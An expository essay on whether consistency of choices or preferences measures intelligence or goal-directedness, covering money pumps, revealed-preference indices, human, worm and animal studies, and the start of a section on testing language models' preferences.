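# Does coherence of behaviour or preferences measure intelligence or goal-directedness?

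## What coherence, intelligence and goal-directedness mean

In research on minds and machines, coherence means consistency in what a person, animal, organisation or computer program chooses and does. Some researchers treat it as a sign of intelligence or of having goals. Others hold that a very simple device can be perfectly consistent and that the most intelligent people are often inconsistent. Part of the disagreement arises because researchers use "coherence" for several different quantities, and a finding about one may not hold for another.

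Consistency is an appealing measure because an observer can check whether a system's choices fit together without knowing what the system wants. If consistency rose and fell with intelligence or goal-directedness, a record of behaviour would be enough to detect either one in a crow, a company or an AI system.

Much of the current interest in coherence comes from AI safety. In 2023 the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein pointed out an unstated premise in a common argument that AI could destroy humanity. The argument supposes a machine far more intelligent than people with a slightly wrong goal, but it works only if the machine also pursues that goal with inhuman consistency. A highly intelligent but erratic machine would cause harm more like industrial accidents. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) treats consistency as desirable, because nobody can rely on an agent outside its training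 conditions if its choice in one situation gives no clue to its choice in the next. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), which considers which AI systems might count as minds, treats consistency over time as part of having preferences.

### Preferences, utilities and policies

A preference ranks one outcome above another. Someone who prefers tea to coffee will choose tea when offered both (a revealed preference) or say they prefer it when asked (a stated preference). Preferences are transitive if anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, so a person who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water also prefers tea to water. They are complete if, for every pair of outcomes, the person either prefers one or considers the two equally good. Someone torn between jobs in two cities, who stays just as torn when one employer adds $100 a year, has incomplete preferences. If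 they had considered the jobs equally good, the extra $100 would have made them prefer the better-paid one. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a study of language models' preferences, uses "coherent" only for preferences that are both complete and transitive.

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. The tea drinker's utility function could assign 10 to tea, 6 to coffee and 0 to water, or it could assign 3, 2 and 1, because only the order of the numbers matters when every outcome is certain.

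With gambles, the spacing matters too. The expected utility of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, each weighted by its probability. On the 10–6–0 scale, a coin toss between tea and water is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so the tea drinker should take a sure coffee at 6. On the 3–2–1 scale the same coin toss is worth 2, exactly as much as the coffee. A person's preferences fit expected utility theory if there is some utility function *u* such that the person likes gamble X at least as much as gamble Y exactly when

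Σ *u*(*o*) *p*<sub>X</sub>(*o*) ≥ Σ *u*(*o*) *p*<sub>Y</sub>(*o*),

where the sums run over the possible outcomes *o* and *p* is the probability of each. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, derives this from four axioms, at least for gambles with finitely many outcomes. Two of them are completeness and transitivity. Independence requires that mixing the same third gamble into both options, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking alone. Continuity, roughly, rules out outcomes so good or so bad that no change in the odds could ever offset them.

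A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A mouse that can smell which side the cheese is on, and walks towards it eight times in ten, has a policy of 0.8 towards and 0.2 away. An observer can estimate a policy by watching behaviour, but inferring preferences from that policy is hard. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) points out that any behaviour is consistent with some utility function.

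### The money pump

The usual argument that rational preferences contain no cycles is the money pump. Gustafsson retells its first version, which Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes published in 1955. A job candidate prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, because the better title is worth more to the candidate than the small difference in pay. The candidate prefers the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000 for the same reason. But the candidate prefers the assistant professorship to the full professorship, because the $1,000 difference in pay outweighs the better title. The candidate starts with the full professorship, and the dean charges for each change of contract.

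| Trade | Contract handed back | Contract received | Price | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full, $5,000 | Assistant, $6,000 | $20 | $20 |
| 2 | Assistant, $6,000 | Associate, $5,500 | $20 | $40 |
| 3 | Associate, $5,500 | Full, $5,000 | $20 | $60 |

The candidate prefers the result of each trade to what they had before it, but after three trades they hold the original contract and are $60 poorer, and the dean can offer the same trades again.

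Sensible tastes can produce cycles like this. In another of Gustafsson's examples, a coffee drinker cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and in both cases prefers less sugar for the sake of health. The drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three because it is sweeter. So the drinker prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

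The simple money pump works only against people who judge each trade on its own. A candidate who knew about all three offers beforehand could foresee the loss and refuse. Gustafsson accepts this and constructs pumps designed to work against agents with foresight. Even if these succeed, they show that cyclic preferences are irrational, not that capable agents lack them. According to AI Impacts, the threat of loss would remove a cycle only if the agent could detect it, stood to lose enough to make it a priority, cared about the loss, and had the power to change its own preferences. Most people with some cyclic preferences are never offered a series of trades that exploits them.

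### Intelligence and its stand-ins

The working definition of intelligence here comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, who boiled down a collection of psychologists' definitions to "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) still reviews it as one of the main candidates for a general definition. In the formal version an agent is a policy π. An environment μ responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, and V is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale capped at 1. The agent's intelligence is then

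Υ(π) = Σ 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V(π, μ),

summed over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward stays within the cap. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Every extra bit halves the weight, so simple environments count most, but no single environment decides the score. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, earns a very high V at chess and little anywhere else. Legg and Hutter place it below a crude learner that merely keeps a table of which actions have brought reward.

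In this definition, the environment sets the agent's goals through the reward. A high Υ means that an agent is good at getting whatever the tester rewards, but it does not tell us what the agent would pursue if left alone. Intelligence in this sense is therefore a different property from having goals of one's own, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

Nobody can compute Υ exactly, because no procedure computes K. Studies of language models, the programs behind chatbots, instead use the model's size or its score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Treating ability as roughly one quantity has decent support. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) finds that a single underlying dimension accounts for 79.4% of the variation in benchmark scores among leading models, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*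 (2026) finds 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) likewise finds that one capability number per model predicts scores well, although some models have uneven abilities, such as strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

Benchmark scores can rank models roughly by general ability, but they are much weaker evidence about any particular mental skill. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that model rankings on a "reasoning" benchmark often matched rankings on "knowledge" benchmarks about as closely as they matched rankings on other reasoning benchmarks. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review in which more than half of the benchmarks had either a contested definition of what they were meant to measure or no definition.

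### Goal-directedness

Accounts of goals usually start from the intentional stance, a way of predicting behaviour that the philosopher Dennett (1981) described in *True Believers*. An observer treats the object as a rational agent and works out what it ought to believe, given its position, and what it ought to want. The observer then predicts that it will act to get what it wants in light of what it believes. In Dennett's view, to have beliefs and desires is just to be a system whose behaviour can be reliably predicted this way.

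Dennett holds that whether something has goals does not depend only on the observer. Anyone can adopt the intentional stance towards anything, but whether the resulting predictions come true is a matter of fact. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with indefinitely many different movements of the fingers and vocal cords. A physicist who tracked every movement but never noticed the purpose would have missed a real pattern.

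Dennett also saw that the method can work too easily. An observer can perfectly predict a lectern's behaviour by treating it as an agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. Dennett excludes the lectern because the observer already knew it would stay put and made up the desire to match. Under the working definition of goal-directedness, an observer can therefore ascribe a goal to a system when doing so predicts more about its behaviour than the observer already knew.

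*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turned Dennett's idea into a measure of how much better a goal predicts a policy than random guessing does. This is a weaker test than Dennett's, which compares the goal's predictions with what an observer already knows. Low ability can also make an agent seem less goal-directed than it is. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that an agent that keeps failing to reach a target may lack the skill rather than the goal.

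### Five things called coherence

Researchers have used the word "coherence", or something close to it, for at least these properties:

- No preference cycles: the choices never run in a circle, as those of the candidate with the three contracts do.
- Fit to one utility function: a single set of scores accounts for the choices, perhaps with some allowance for noise, as when one score per dish is enough to reproduce everything a diner orders in a year.
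- Predictability from a goal: assuming a goal makes the behaviour easier to forecast, as with a mouse that heads for the cheese wherever the experimenter puts it.
- Repeatability across attempts: the same task produces the same result each time, right or wrong, as with a pupil who always writes that seven eights are 54.
- Persistence over a long task: late actions serve the same end as early ones, as with a builder who on the thirtieth day is still following the plan from the first.

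Some of these are related. Choices that exactly fit one utility function can't contain cycles, though choices without cycles can still treat risk in a way that is inconsistent with maximizing expected utility. Others are nearly independent. The pupil always gives the same answer, but we can't tell from that whether the pupil will finish a term's project.

Papers on coherence differ in which of these meanings they use. Mazeika and colleagues count cycles and test how well a utility function fits. MacDermott and colleagues measure how well a goal predicts behaviour. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, study repeatability, meaning whether a model makes the same mistake again when it repeats a task. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, survey ways of evaluating AI agents and list "temporal coherence", which is close to persistence, as a separate dimension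 from goal-directed behaviour. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) asked survey raters a single question that combined several of these meanings. Two studies can therefore report opposite trends in "coherence" and both be correct.

### What a valid measure needs

To measure intelligence or goal-directedness, one of these properties should rise with the thing it is meant to measure, stay low where that thing is absent, and not be driven by something else. Shoe size meets only the first condition as a measure of reading ability. Across a primary school, it rises with reading ability, but age drives both, and an adult who never learned to read also has large feet.

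Social scientists have standard names for checks of this kind. A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same thing, and discriminant validity if it agrees less with measures of different things. Desai and colleagues applied both checks to AI benchmarks and found some clear failures. Under one scoring method, a well-known test of social bias produced model rankings closer to those of the reasoning benchmarks than to those of other bias tests. In some cases, benchmarks with the same question or scoring format agreed more than benchmarks on the same subject did.

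Measures of coherence have the same weakness. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) measures the coherence of a language model's preferences by how often they form cycles, and acknowledges that the count is affected by position bias, a habit of picking whichever option stands in a particular place. For example, if a model always picks the first option listed and is asked about A or B, then B or C, then C or A, it picks A, B and C, which makes a cycle. If the order within each pair is random, two of the eight equally likely combinations produce a cycle. The model will therefore show cycles in a quarter of all triples, the same rate as choosing at random, even though it follows a fixed rule. If weaker models have more of this bias, cycles will become less frequent as capability rises, even if the models' preferences stay the same.

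### Three test cases

Three simple cases are useful for checking any proposed measure. The simplest is a thermostat that turns the boiler on when the room falls below 20 °C and off when it gets warmer. It behaves consistently and persistently, and a goal predicts what it does. Dennett attributes about half a dozen beliefs to it, and notes that the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to different equipment. A valid measure of intelligence should give the thermostat a very low score, though a measure of goal-directedness may reasonably give it a score above zero.

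The next example is a program that gives the same answer to every question. Its behaviour is perfectly repeatable, but it has no ability and, on any ordinary view, no goal, so both kinds of measure should put it at or near the bottom. A narrow test can still give it a high score. In a game that Legg and Hutter describe, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, and no heads or two heads a quarter of the time each, so a program that can only answer "one" plays optimally. If the coins are heavily biased towards heads, an intelligent player will notice after a while and switch to "two", but the program will keep answering "one".

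The last case is a capable person with many unrelated projects, such as a surgeon who also restores boats, plays in a string quartet and is fighting the council over a bypass. Each project makes sense as the pursuit of a goal, but no single simple goal explains them all. The surgeon drops some projects for months at a time, and a patient observer could probably find a cycle in the surgeon's preferences. A measure that ranks the surgeon below the thermostat may be a fair measure of singleness of purpose, but not of intelligence.

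## Consistency of choice in people and animals, and what it says about ability

Researchers can use a list of prices and purchases to score how consistently someone chooses. They have scored Dutch householders, Californian students and a worm with 302 neurons this way, and *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023) applied the same score to a language model. People and animals are good subjects for testing whether choice consistency measures ability, because we have other evidence of their abilities, such as schooling, test scores or the size of a nervous system.

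### From purchases to a score

Each purchase is evidence about how the buyer ranks the chosen bundle against others they could have afforded. Suppose that apples cost 2 and pears cost 1, and a shopper with 10 to spend buys four apples and two pears (4, 2). Two apples and four pears (2, 4) would have cost only 8, leaving 2 for more fruit. If more fruit is always better, the shopper must strictly prefer (4, 2) to (2, 4). A week later the prices have swapped, and the same shopper buys (2, 4).

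| Prices (apple, pear) | Cost of (4, 2) | Cost of (2, 4) | Shopper buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 10 | 8 | (4, 2) |
| (1, 2) | 8 | 10 | (2, 4) |

By the same reasoning, the shopper now strictly prefers (2, 4). No fixed ranking of the two bundles can account for both purchases.

To state the general rule, let *x*<sub>i</sub> be the bundle that the buyer chose on occasion *i*, *p*<sub>i</sub> the prices that day, and *p*<sub>i</sub> · *x*<sub>i</sub> the bill. The buyer directly reveals a preference for *x*<sub>i</sub> over *x*<sub>j</sub> if

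*p*<sub>i</sub> · *x*<sub>i</sub> ≥ *p*<sub>i</sub> · *x*<sub>j</sub>,

which means that *x*<sub>j</sub> would have cost no more than the buyer spent. A chain of such comparisons reveals a preference indirectly. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) requires that whenever a buyer reveals a preference for *x*<sub>i</sub> over *x*<sub>j</sub>, directly or through a chain, *x*<sub>i</sub> cost at least as much as *x*<sub>j</sub> on the day the buyer chose *x*<sub>j</sub>. The shopper breaks this rule, because (4, 2) cost 8 on the day the shopper paid 10 for (2, 4).

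The economist Afriat proved in 1967 that purchases satisfying GARP always fit some utility function in which more is better. Purchases that violate GARP, meaning those that contain cycles, fit none. The survey *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024) therefore treats the absence of cycles as the only testable implication of utility maximisation.

Hardly anyone passes a long consistency test. In *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior*, every subject violated GARP at least once. The median number of violations was 59 for subjects and about 4,570 for simulated random choosers, so a pass-or-fail score would have hidden how much more consistent the subjects were.

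The usual graded score is Afriat's critical cost efficiency index. To compute it, multiply what the buyer spent each time by a number *e* between 0 and 1, and count the purchase as evidence only against bundles that would have cost no more than this reduced sum:

*e* (*p*<sub>i</sub> · *x*<sub>i</sub>) ≥ *p*<sub>i</sub> · *x*<sub>j</sub>.

As *e* falls, fewer comparisons count, so conflicts disappear. The index is the largest *e* at which no conflict remains. Each time, our shopper spent 10 and passed over a bundle costing 8. When *e* is 0.9, the reduced sum is 9, which is still more than 8, so the conflict remains. When *e* is 0.8, the reduced sum is exactly 8, and the shopper could be indifferent between the two bundles without contradiction, so the index is 0.8.

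The missing 0.2 is the fraction of the budget that the shopper wasted. In the first week the shopper paid 10 for (4, 2), but the second week's purchase suggests that (2, 4), which cost 8 that week, would have been at least as good. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) defends this reading and finds the index easy to interpret, while acknowledging that other economists have criticised it.

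The index depends only on the most severe violation, as *Influence of memory processes on choice-consistency* points out, so a single misclick can lower the score of someone whose choices are otherwise consistent. Other indices avoid this. The Houtman–Maks index is the size of the largest set of choices that are consistent with each other, which for the shopper is one out of two. Another index measures how much money a trader could extract with a money pump, which here would be 4 out of the 20 spent.

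### High scores without good choices

A shopper can get a perfect consistency score by following a simple rule, such as spending everything on apples whatever they cost. With 10 to spend, this shopper buys 5 apples when they cost 2 each and 10 when they cost 1. Buying 10 reveals a preference for 10 apples over 5, because 5 were also affordable. Buying 5 doesn't contradict that preference, because 10 apples would have cost 20 at the higher price. The same holds for any two purchases of different sizes, since the shopper couldn't afford the larger one when making the smaller one. The purchases therefore never conflict, and the index stays at 1 however many are recorded. A utility function that counts apples fits them all.

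Someone who strongly prefers apples would get this score, and so would someone who always presses the left-hand button without looking at the prices. The button-presser, like a program that gives the same answer to every question, is perfectly consistent but shows no ability.

A shopper who chooses at random can also get a perfect score if the test is too short. Suppose the shopper picks a random point on the budget line for each of the two price days in the table. The first-day bundle has *x* apples and 10 − 2*x* pears, with *x* anywhere from 0 to 5. On the second day it would cost *x* + 2(10 − 2*x*) = 20 − 3*x*, which is within the budget of 10 only if *x* is at least 10/3, the top third of the range. By symmetry, the second-day bundle is affordable on the first day a third of the time. The choices conflict only if each bundle is affordable on the other day, which has a probability of 1/9,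 so the random shopper scores a perfect 1 eight times out of nine.

Bronars (1987) devised the standard check for this. The experimenter simulates many random choosers on the same budgets that the real participants face. The share of random choosers that violates GARP is the test's power. If the power is low, a real participant's perfect score is little evidence that they weren't choosing at random.

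### Consistency and ability in people

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) ran a test of this kind in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, with 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent Dutch-speaking households. In each of 25 rounds, participants divided points between two accounts. The exchange rate between the accounts changed from round to round, sometimes favouring one and sometimes the other. The computer then picked one account, with equal chances, and only the points in it counted. At the end, the computer drew one round and paid €0.25 for each point that counted in that round.

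The participants' average index was 0.881. Choi and colleagues also simulated 25,000 random choosers, who all violated GARP and averaged 0.659. More than half of the participants scored above 0.925, compared with only about 5% of the random choosers. Even so, only 269 participants (22.8%) had no GARP violations.

People with less education wasted 2.6 percentage points more of their budgets than people with more education. People with low incomes wasted 3.3 points more than people with high incomes, women 2.4 points more than men, and older participants 5.1 points more than younger ones. These differences are statistically significant but small. The education gap is less than a tenth of the difference between a random chooser's score and a perfect score.

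The link with cognitive tests is weak too. Choi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.193 between the consistency index and the number of right answers on the Cognitive Reflection Test, among the 467 participants who had taken it. The test has three questions, each with an intuitive but wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and participants have to work out the price of the ball. The intuitive answer is 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents.

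They compare this with Burks and colleagues (2009), who measured another kind of consistency. In their experiments, people went down a list in which one of two options kept improving, so a consistent person should switch to it once and never switch back. The correlation between IQ and this kind of consistency was about 0.22. With correlations of this size, each measure accounts for 4 or 5% of the variation in the other. If both scores followed bell curves and we picked two people at random, the one with the higher test score would also be the more consistent about 56 or 57 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance.

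### Ability, attention or noise?

Choi and colleagues list several reasons why someone might score below 1: miscalculations, slips of the hand, simple rules that happen to produce conflicts, and tastes that shift during the session with something the experimenter can't see. They also note that people sometimes choose consistently *because* they find the task hard and fall back on a simple rule.

The button-presser is an extreme case of this. In the experiment, 29 participants behaved similarly, putting nearly all their points in the same account almost every time. Both accounts had an equal chance of paying, so whenever the favoured account was the more expensive one, they accepted fewer points for the same odds, which no attitude to risk would justify.

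To catch such choices, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each participant's record, with the accounts and their prices swapped. Because the accounts are interchangeable, a sensible person's choices should be consistent with their mirror image. For example, the purchase of (4, 2) at prices (2, 1) scores 1 on its own. Its mirror image is (2, 4) at prices (1, 2), which is the shopper's second purchase, so the pair scores 0.8. For the Dutch participants, the average score fell from 0.881 to 0.733. Some of that fall is automatic, because a record twice as long has more room for conflicts, but some bad choices had plainly been counted as consistent in the raw index.

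Temporary states of mind don't seem to explain much about how consistent people's choices are. *Objective Physiological Measurements but Not Subjective Reports Moderate the Effect of Hunger* found no significant effect of hunger on consistency in a similar task. In the Dutch data, response times were almost unrelated to people's scores (correlation −0.075).

More seriously, the index may not measure a stable trait of the person. Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues examined eight datasets with over 1,600 participants in *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements* (2022). They calculated reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between people. By the standard they adopted, values below 0.5 are poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, and above 0.75 good.

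In their own experiments, people divided money between themselves and their best friend at varying rates of exchange. When 148 people did 40 rounds and then repeated them, the index had a reliability between 0.43 and 0.52, depending on how the screen showed the options. When 97 of them came back about five months later, the reliability was 0.51. It was lower when only the display changed. In a study with 53 people, scores on three versions of the same task had a reliability of 0.07 on the first attempt and 0.36 on the second. In the Dutch data of Choi and colleagues, comparing one half of each person's rounds with the other half gave a reliability of 0.503.

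Low reliability could mean that people make many random slips, or that they hardly differ. Nitsch and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. Letting participants revise some of their choices should have removed slips, but it made neither the participants more consistent nor the index more reliable. Most people also scored close to the top of the scale. In the study of 148 people, 43% said they tried to share the payout fairly and 29% said they tried to maximise the total. Anyone who applies either rule without slips scores a perfect 1, so it's not surprising that the index doesn't distinguish well between people.

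Unreliable scores make correlations look smaller than they are. The standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the reliability, which would raise the 0.193 between consistency and the Cognitive Reflection Test to about 0.27. Correcting for noise in the three-question test as well would raise it somewhat further. The index distinguishes people from random choosers very well, but it is rather bad at distinguishing people from each other, and even with the corrected correlation it would be a poor substitute for a test of ability.

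### Worms, slime moulds and hungry animals

Passing a GARP test does not take a large brain. Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023), in *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods as if maximizing economic utility*, tested a microscopic worm with 302 neurons. They held each worm by the middle at the border between two streams of bacteria, one of which was better food for growth. The worm's head swung between the streams while electrodes recorded every pump of its throat. The researchers treated these pumps as money, so diluting a food raised its price because each pump brought in fewer bacteria.

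Like shoppers, the worms responded to price. They preferred the better food at equal prices, but used most of their pumps to eat the poorer one when the better one was diluted enough, which raised its price. Across seven combinations of prices and budgets, their average choices never violated GARP.

Two features of the design made the test easier to pass than it sounds. Each worm faced only one of the seven combinations, so the test applied to group averages, where individual slips average out. The test also had little power, since random choosers would have passed it 87% of the time. Katzen and colleagues therefore fitted a curve to the worms' behaviour and used it to predict choices on a harder set of eleven budgets, which random choosers would pass only 6% of the time. They estimated from the curve that worms would have at least a 98% chance of passing, but nobody has tested worms on those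 eleven budgets.

Still, the worms choose by about the simplest method possible. As a worm moves, it bends its head further towards the side where the attractive chemicals are getting stronger. Nobody would conclude that worms make better decisions than the Dutch adults, even though more than three quarters of those adults violated GARP at least once and the average worm did not. Katzen and colleagues distinguish three things that people tend to conflate under the word "rational", none of which requires either of the others: making consistent choices, reasoning logically, and behaving in a way that spreads one's genes.

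The same species is less consistent when choosing between odours. Its preferences between pairs of odours are mostly transitive, but with a considerable number of exceptions. Adding a third odour usually doesn't change how it ranks the first two, though there are many exceptions here too. Latty and Beekman (2011) found that a third option could change the preferences of a slime mould, which has no nervous system, and other experiments have shown the same in people. Consistency in these studies varies with the task at least as much as with brain size.

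Some inconsistencies may help an animal survive. In *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016) describe a model by Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007) of an animal getting through the winter. The animal uses one unit of energy in each period, can store up to 40, and dies if its store reaches zero. It can feed in one of three patches, each with some chance of finding two units and some chance of meeting a predator.

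| Patch | Chance of finding food | Average energy gain per period | Chance of death by predator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0 | none |
| B | 55% | 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| C | 75% | 0.5 | 1 in 100,000 |

An animal with reserves between 15 and 38 units has the best chance of survival if it chooses B over A, C over B, and A over C. These choices form a cycle, even though C offers a better chance of food than B at the same risk. The cycle makes sense because the animal will face the same pair of patches again in later periods. If the pair is A and C, it can stay safe in A for now because C will refill its reserves quickly when they run low. If the pair is A and B, refilling is slow, so it must start taking risks much earlier. Arkes and colleagues remark that keeping one's preferences transitive in this situation is not worth dying for.

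This is a calculation about an ideal animal, not an observation of a real one, but it illustrates how an observer can mistake a steady purpose for inconsistency. The animal in the model always makes the choice that maximises its chance of surviving the winter. Its choices appear circular only to an observer who describes the options as "A", "B" and "C" and leaves out what else will be available later.

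People do the same for social reasons. In an example that Arkes and colleagues adapt from the economist Amartya Sen, a polite dinner guest declines the last apple but would have taken one if there had been two. Adding the second apple reverses the guest's choice between an apple and nothing, even though the guest consistently follows the rule of not taking the last one.

### Coherence and correspondence

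Judging these cases requires choosing a standard. The psychologist Kenneth Hammond (1996) distinguished coherence, which is whether a person's judgements and choices fit with each other, from correspondence, which is whether they fit the world, for instance whether a forecast comes true or a treatment works. Dunwoody (2009), in *Theories of truth as assessment criteria in judgment and decision making*, reports Hammond's claim that researchers' conclusions about people's competence depend on which standard they use.

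Coherent beliefs can be less accurate than incoherent ones. Someone who gives a 99% probability to HIV not being the cause of AIDS, and 1% to its being the cause, has coherent beliefs. Arkes and colleagues cite an estimate that a similar belief within the South African government led to some 330,000 deaths by delaying treatment. Someone who gives 99.9% to HIV being the cause and 1% to its not being the cause is incoherent, because the probabilities add up to more than 100%, but is far closer to the truth.

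Definitions of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, such as Legg and Hutter's, use correspondence as the standard, because success depends on what happens in the environment. Whether coherence is a sign of intelligence is then a factual question about how often the two occur together. Arkes and colleagues know of only one study that compared the coherence of people's beliefs with their accuracy on a decision of real consequence. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer asked 125 academics, nearly all economists, about screening for prostate cancer. They checked whether each person's probability estimates obeyed Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, and whether the same estimates matched the medical research. The correlation was zero, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. One survey on one medical question can't settle the matter,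 but its respondents had unusual training in this kind of consistency.

Arkes and colleagues mainly argue that researchers take it for granted that incoherence is harmful. They searched the literature for evidence of harm. In 107 articles on money pumps, they found no one who had been repeatedly exploited through cyclic preferences. None of 200 publications on the effect of adding a third option showed any harm. They also asked a mailing list of about 1,000 researchers for examples in which incoherence had made people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. They received ten suggestions, and only one of those they had not already seen deserved a closer look.

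They found slightly more on preference reversals, which occur when someone chooses lottery A over lottery B but asks a higher price for B. Suppose the prices are $3 for A and $5 for B. A trader can sell the person B for $5, swap it for the preferred A, and buy A back for $3, making a $2 profit. Of 1,036 articles, four tested whether reversals cost people anything, and in all four, people learned from the loss. In one experiment, a third of choices were reversals at the start and fewer than 5% were after nine rounds of exploitation. In another, a group's reversals fell from 55 to 1 after three trades. Reversals can last much longer when nobody exploits them, and in one experiment with real money they did not decline over six rounds.

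This fits the conditions AI Impacts set out for preference cycles to disappear, above all that the agent must notice its losses and care about them. It also makes consistency weaker evidence of ability. The people in these experiments became more consistent because inconsistency had started to cost them money, not because they grew more intelligent in nine rounds. A high score may therefore reflect experience with a particular kind of choice more than general talent.

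Another argument is that complete coherence is out of reach for anyone with many beliefs. Arkes and colleagues imagine a person who knows 150 people and holds 20 beliefs about each. Those 3,000 beliefs form 4,498,500 pairs, and checking one pair a second would take 156 eight-hour working days. (Arkes and colleagues say over six years, which looks like an arithmetic error.) Checking pairs isn't enough either, because three beliefs can conflict when no two of them do. If this is right, a mind with more beliefs has more ways to be inconsistent, and comparing agents by their coherence will tend to favour simple ones, such as thermostats, over complex ones.

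Arkes and colleagues accept that coherence can be useful. For example, male fish of one species watch their rivals fight and work out, by transitive inference, which would be too strong to challenge. A fish that couldn't do this might attack the strongest male in the group and be injured. They also concede that a lack of evidence that incoherence does harm doesn't show that it is harmless. Researchers may seldom have looked for harm, or may have found none and not published the result. Their one example of inconsistent people doing better was an unpublished study of more than 800 participants, in which those with inconsistent preferences over time earned more.

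### The link with wealth

The best reply to this argument comes from the Dutch experiment. It appeared the year before *How Bad Is Incoherence?* went online, but Arkes and colleagues do not cite it. Choi and colleagues compared the consistency of the person in charge of each household's finances with the household's wealth. In their main sample of 517 households, those where this person scored one standard deviation higher on the consistency index had about 18% more wealth, after allowing for income, education, occupation, age and household make-up.

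The experiment could have picked up many other differences between wealthier and poorer people, so Choi and colleagues added further controls one at a time. Controlling for past income, attitudes to risk, conscientiousness and expected length of life barely changed the result. Controlling for scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test reduced the estimate somewhat, but consistency still had some predictive power of its own. One more right answer on that test went with about 12% more wealth.

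The estimate is not very precise. If there were no link, a result at least this strong would arise by chance about 1.7% of the time, or about 5.4% of the time when the researchers used wealth in euros instead of its logarithm. The finding is also a correlation, so it doesn't show that good decisions made these households rich.

The mirror-image score, which penalises obviously bad choices, should be the better measure of decision-making ability, yet it added nothing to the ordinary index's prediction of wealth. Another research team had tested many of the same people with different gambles and estimated how often each of them chose at random. Choosing at random less often on that test went with 17% more wealth per standard deviation, about as much as for the index. But the two measures had a correlation of only 0.178, much lower than it should be if both were good measures of one underlying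 ability.

Choi and colleagues and Arkes and colleagues can nevertheless both be right, because they studied different questions. Arkes and colleagues looked for losses caused by incoherence itself, and no trader was taking Dutch households' savings by exploiting their preference cycles. Choi and colleagues treat inconsistency as a symptom. A person who handles 25 small budgets carelessly may handle a mortgage carelessly too. They have some evidence for this. People whose choices were one standard deviation more consistent were 4.7 percentage points more likely to own a home, in a country whose tax system strongly favoured owners. On this reading, inconsistency in a well-designed test is a weak warning sign about a person's other decisions. The test is informative because people bring roughly the same kind of mind to the experiment and to the mortgage, but there is no guarantee of that similarity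 when comparing a person with a worm.

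## Whether more capable language models choose more consistently

Language models are easier to compare with one another than different species are, because they can all answer the same questions and each has benchmark scores. Questioning them is also cheap. *AI Revealed Preferences* tested 20 models for about $800. That paper and Mazeika and colleagues both found that more capable models have fewer preference cycles. On some other tests of consistency, larger models do no better than smaller ones, or do worse.

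### From forced choices to a score

The usual test begins with a forced choice, in which the experimenter shows a model two options, labelled A and B, and asks which it prefers. Mazeika and colleagues used sentences about the state of the world, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and told the model to reply with only "A" or "B".

Models answer partly at random, and many favour one letter, so Mazeika and colleagues ask each question ten times with the options in each order. Suppose a model picks the fall in poverty over the kayak ten times out of ten when it comes first, and eight times out of ten when it comes second. The estimated probability that it prefers the fall in poverty is then 18 out of 20, or 0.9. A model that always answers "A" picks the fall in poverty ten times in one order and never in the other, which gives 0.5, the same as for an indifferent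 model.

The next step is to give every option a score. Mazeika and colleagues had 500 outcomes, which make 124,750 pairs, so they asked about a selection of pairs and fitted a random utility model to the answers. In their version, called a Thurstonian model, the utility of each outcome varies around a mean μ with variance σ², following a bell curve. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

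P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²) ),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. *AI Revealed Preferences* uses a close relative, the Bradley–Terry model, in which each option has a score β and the option listed first gets a bonus α:

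ln( P / (1 − P) ) = β<sub>first</sub> − β<sub>second</sub> + α.

A negative α means that the model favours whatever comes second.

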